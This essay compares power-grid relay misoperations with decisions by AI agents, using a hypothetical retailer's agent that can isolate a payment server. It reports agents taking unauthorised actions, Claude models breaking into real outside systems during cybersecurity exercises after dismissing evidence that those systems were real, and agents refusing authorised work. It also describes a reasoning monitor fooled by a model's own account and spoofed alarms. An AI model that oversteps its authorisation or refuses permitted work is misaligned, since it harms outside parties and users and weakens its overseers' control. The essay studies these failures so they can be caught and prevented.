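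Engineers usually review each other's settings, and digital relays record what they measured during a disturbance. Under the North American standard PRC-004, owners must work out whether a trip was a misoperation. If it was, they must look for the cause and normally plan a correction.

Many mistakes still get through. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 1,085 misoperations and 19,370 operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020. The most common causes were incorrect settings and relay failures. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) attributes 41% of misoperations in western North America in 2024 to incorrect settings and 14% to relay failures. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* counts 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations in the region in the last three months of 2025, a rate of 4.3%.

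A digital relay can test itself, but Barnes and colleagues point out that these tests can't detect incorrect settings. They also cite evidence that maintenance becomes the main source of hidden failures, because a technician may forget to restore the original settings. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers a region around the Great Lakes and the mid-Atlantic, describes similar mistakes, such as test switches left open and settings loaded into the wrong relay. In 2024, one such error left a generator connected during a fault.

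The misoperation rate is a share of operations, so a relay that correctly doesn't trip all year isn't counted. A rate of 5.6% therefore doesn't mean that relays are wrong 5.6% of the time. The rate also depends on how often real faults happen. ReliabilityFirst finds higher rates in winter, when less lightning means fewer correct trips.

This matters for an agent that guards against rare threats. The retailer expected three needless isolations of the payment server a year and one justified isolation every five years. Over five years, 15 of the 16 isolations would be misoperations, a rate of 94%, yet the authorisation would still be worth $40,000 a year. The retailer should therefore compare the number of needless isolations with the number it expected, and should not expect the agent's misoperation rate to match a relay's.

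### Testing an agent on both sides of a line

The payment-server agent reads logs, messages and web pages, which can contain almost anything. It can send any command its tools accept, and its answer may depend on the wording of a request. No equation gives the right answer. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) tried to test agents' decisions in a way that resembles testing a relay at 78 and 82 kilometres.

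The test has 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases and similar matters. Each gives an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 pairs meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either to move a thumbnail to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or to delete it permanently. Other pairs vary whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, or whether other people will see the result. Ten models answered every scenario five times.

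Making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which models chose to act by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Higher stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. These figures are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs for these two features also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. The rate fell most, by at least 78 points in every model, when the user had not asked for the action.

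Scoring the models only on agreement with human labels would have hidden much of this. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for certain phrases, such as words that suggest risk, and deliberately built it after seeing the scenarios. The rule agreed with the labels on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only nine of the 48 pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the labels more often than any other model, but how often it acted did not change in any of the 12 pairs about stakes. A company that checked only the overall score might choose an agent that treats a $10 mistake and a $10,000 mistake alike.

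The labels are uncertain. Three computer-science students labelled all 156 scenarios separately, and all three agreed on only 79. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.54 on whether to act at all and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose. Each student matched the other two on 74–80% of scenarios, so the best model, at 73.4%, agreed with the majority almost as often as a person would. The students were also less strict than the models about unrequested actions, and their majority would still have acted in eight of 12 such cases.

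Models changed their answers when the question's format changed. Pochampally gave each model 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats, including a shorter version, a reordered list of options and an open question. The share of cases in which the model chose to act varied by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model. Even when asked the identical question five times, the least consistent model gave the same answer every time on only about half of the scenarios.

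One successful test therefore proves much less about an agent than about a relay. If an agent wrongly isolates a server in 1% of runs, it has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent runs without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A company that wants to be fairly sure the rate is below 1% needs about 300 clean runs, and the results only apply to situations like the ones it tested. It should repeat the tests after a new model version or a change to the instructions.

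### Why tests disagree about how cautious agents are

SteerBench-Work asked models to judge a proposed action and found that they wrongly held more than a quarter of authorised work. AuthorizationBench gave agents tools and a task, and they took unauthorised actions in about a fifth of runs. DelegationBench offers a better comparison of the two formats because it tested the same models on the same 48 scenarios in both.

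In the second format, the model received the request and 15 simulated tools, and had three turns to choose its own action or ask the user a question. Every model asked less often in this format than when it judged the proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

A list of options that includes asking for permission reminds a model reviewing a proposed deletion that permission might be needed, whereas a model halfway through tidying a folder gets no such reminder. This could explain part of the conflict, but Pochampally warns that several things changed at once. The tool format hid the proposed action, never mentioned permission and required a different kind of answer, and the experiment can't show which of these made the difference.

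The gap can't be the whole explanation, because judging did not make the models in DelegationBench too cautious. Measured against the students' majority, nine of the ten wrongly chose to act at a higher rate than they wrongly held back. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 54.8% of the cases where most students would not have, and held back in 19.4% of those where most would have acted. SteerBench-Work used the same judging format and found the opposite tendency, so the scenarios or the labels must matter too.

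Many of SteerBench-Work's scenarios involve actions that look alarming but have proper authorisation, such as a debt notice. AuthorizationBench's scenarios come from real cases of overreach, in which the forbidden step often looks like a helpful way to finish the job. If models react mainly to how risky an action looks, they will be too cautious in the first test and overreach in the second. Another test, AgentBoundary, supports this. As Pochampally describes it, models blocked unauthorised actions well but often refused authorised ones that looked risky. Keeping the same ambiguous scenarios and changing one part of the format at a time would settle the matter, but nobody has yet run that experiment.

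The retailer can run its own test without waiting for that experiment. It can give its agent working tools on a copy of the payment server, stage break-ins and harmless backups that look alike, and count both kinds of mistake.

It can also narrow the agent's job. Pochampally gave three of the models cases in which a written policy determined the right answer. Their balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on cases where the model should act and cases where it should ask, was 97.3–100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. These cases were simple and artificial, and the policy left nothing to interpret. But the result is a good reason to write "at least 200 megabytes in a minute" in the authorisation instead of "an unusual amount of data". Ordinary software can then check the number, and staff can test that software at 199 and 201 megabytes, much as they would test a relay.

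### When a model misjudged where it was

A relay behaves the same way on a test bench as in a substation, but an AI model may infer that it is or isn't being tested, and it can be wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. They also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

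Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July and called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models said they believed. Looking closer, it found that they tended to dismiss considerable evidence that the systems were real, which it calls biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

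Investigators reran the models from points in the original records, sometimes after editing the evidence. Stronger evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what Claude Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. Hours of work on the task seem to have distorted the model's judgement.

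Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it almost never checked. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, eventually realised the systems were real and stopped. It did not stop in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. Investigators therefore have to rerun an agent many times, whereas an engineer can learn a lot about a relay by playing a recorded fault back into it once.

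Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, and none of them mixed signs of simulation and reality in an exercise with no permitted solution. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the two later models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network.

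The assessment is Anthropic's account of its own models, though METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, has agreed to investigate. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. The payment-server agent has a different job, but it could make the same kind of error. After treating an alert as a break-in for an hour, it may dismiss signs that a harmless backup caused it. Before letting the agent take a more drastic step, the company could give the raw measurements to a fresh copy of the model without the first copy's reasoning.

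### Faked emergencies

Some of the models in these exercises accepted a false statement that they were in a simulation, and an agent may also accept a false report of an emergency. If it will isolate the payment server whenever it receives a message that a theft is in progress, anyone who can send such a message, such as a competitor or an extortionist, could stop the retailer's sales, even on the busiest shopping day of the year.

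Such a message becomes weaker evidence once people learn that it works. Suppose thieves break in on one night in 1,000, and a warning message arrives on half of those nights but on only one harmless night in 200. The message is 100 times as common on break-in nights, so it raises the chance of a break-in from 0.1% to about 9%. That is above the 4% threshold for isolating a server that the engineer can reconnect after an hour. If a saboteur then starts sending the same message on a quarter of all harmless nights, it is only twice as common on break-in nights, and the chance of a break-in after a message is about 0.2%. An agent that still used the old figure would isolate the server on about 91 nights a year at $25,000 each, costing the company nearly $2.3 million.

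The company can reply that its agent acts on measurements, not messages. The authorisation to isolate the payment server requires both a large amount of outgoing data, counted by a separate network device, and a new administrator account on the server. An outsider could make the server send a lot of harmless data by requesting it, but would normally have to break in to create the account, and a break-in would justify isolating the server. The agent can still treat a warning message as a reason to check the measurements or call the engineer.

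The agent can also require authenticated signals. A digital signature shows which system sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. The warnings about leaked passwords that locked employees out in April 2025 came from Microsoft's login service, but they were wrong.

Relays have the same weakness. In laboratory tests, Subramaniam Rajkumar and colleagues showed that false data can make commercial relays trip needlessly or keep them from tripping during a fault. The communication standard they studied leaves messages unencrypted because a trip command must arrive within about 3–4 milliseconds. The payment-server agent has far more time, so it can check a signature on every signal it relies on.

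Barnes and colleagues describe one way to protect a relay from bad inputs: adding a supervisory system that compares the relay's measurements with those of other meters. But if the meters share the relay's sensors, the system may not detect a failed sensor. At the retailer, an intruder might also make an attack look harmless, for example by forging a note about a planned backup, so the agent should require the same proof to ignore an alarm as to act on one.

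### An agent's misoperation report

After a needless isolation, the company needs to know why it happened. The agent will offer an explanation if somebody asks, but Anthropic's first account of the Claude incidents went wrong partly because it trusted what the models had said. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded it that the systems were simulated. A report should therefore keep the agent's explanation separate from the evidence:

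| Part of the report | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Event | What the agent did or failed to do, when, and whether it was a false trip, a missed trip or a late action |
| Evidence | The measurements, logs and messages as the agent received them, with the source and time of each |
| Settings | The model version, full instructions, tools, thresholds and authorisation in force that night |
| Agent's account | Its stated probability and reasoning, marked as a claim |
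| Approval | What the reviewer saw, what they answered and how long they took |
| Outcome | What was really happening, the harm done and the time needed to undo the action |
| Cause | A wrong setting, missing information, the model's misjudgement, false data, a reviewer's mistake, or unknown |
| Reruns | How often the agent does the same with the same evidence, and with one fact changed |
| Correction | What the company changed, who is responsible, and the test that shows it worked |

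The company should save the evidence and settings automatically when the agent acts, because it can't reconstruct them later if the developer has replaced the model. It also has to be sure its records are complete. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set containing the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

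Investigators should still be able to record a cause as "unknown", but they should be reluctant to. In ReliabilityFirst's region, 17% of misoperations between 2020 and 2024 had a cause recorded as unknown or other. ReliabilityFirst considers the unknown ones likely to recur, because nobody found the problem. NERC accordingly gives a misoperation a higher impact score if its cause is unknown. The score also rises with the importance of the equipment. A company could weight its own reports in a similar way, so that a needless wipe gets more attention than a needless block.

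False trips are easy to find because customers complain within minutes. A missed trip on the grid is also usually noticed, since the fault continues until backup protection disconnects a wider area. But a thief who copies card numbers may leave no sign for months, so a company that waits for complaints will hear mostly about false trips and may raise the agent's threshold too far. To avoid this, it can have an engineer fully investigate a random sample of the alerts on which the agent did nothing.

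Someone other than the agent's owner should read the reports too. Engineers from different companies in ReliabilityFirst's region review each other's misoperation reports every quarter. Misoperations in the region fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024, and ReliabilityFirst believes the reviews have helped. The reviewers still find that owners forget to update reports after learning the cause. NERC (2026) also plans a yearly analysis of misoperations for protection engineers, with the first issue due by the end of 2026. For an agent, the most useful outside reader is probably the model's developer, because copies of the same model at other companies are likely to make the same mistake.

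ReliabilityFirst also warns about owners who rush equipment back into service without a proper diagnosis and then suffer the same misoperation again. The retailer can reconnect its payment server as soon as an engineer knows that the alarm was false, but it can wait until staff have found the cause before restoring the agent's permission to isolate the server. In the meantime, the agent can still block an unfamiliar address and call the engineer, though the company may have to pay someone to be on duty overnight.
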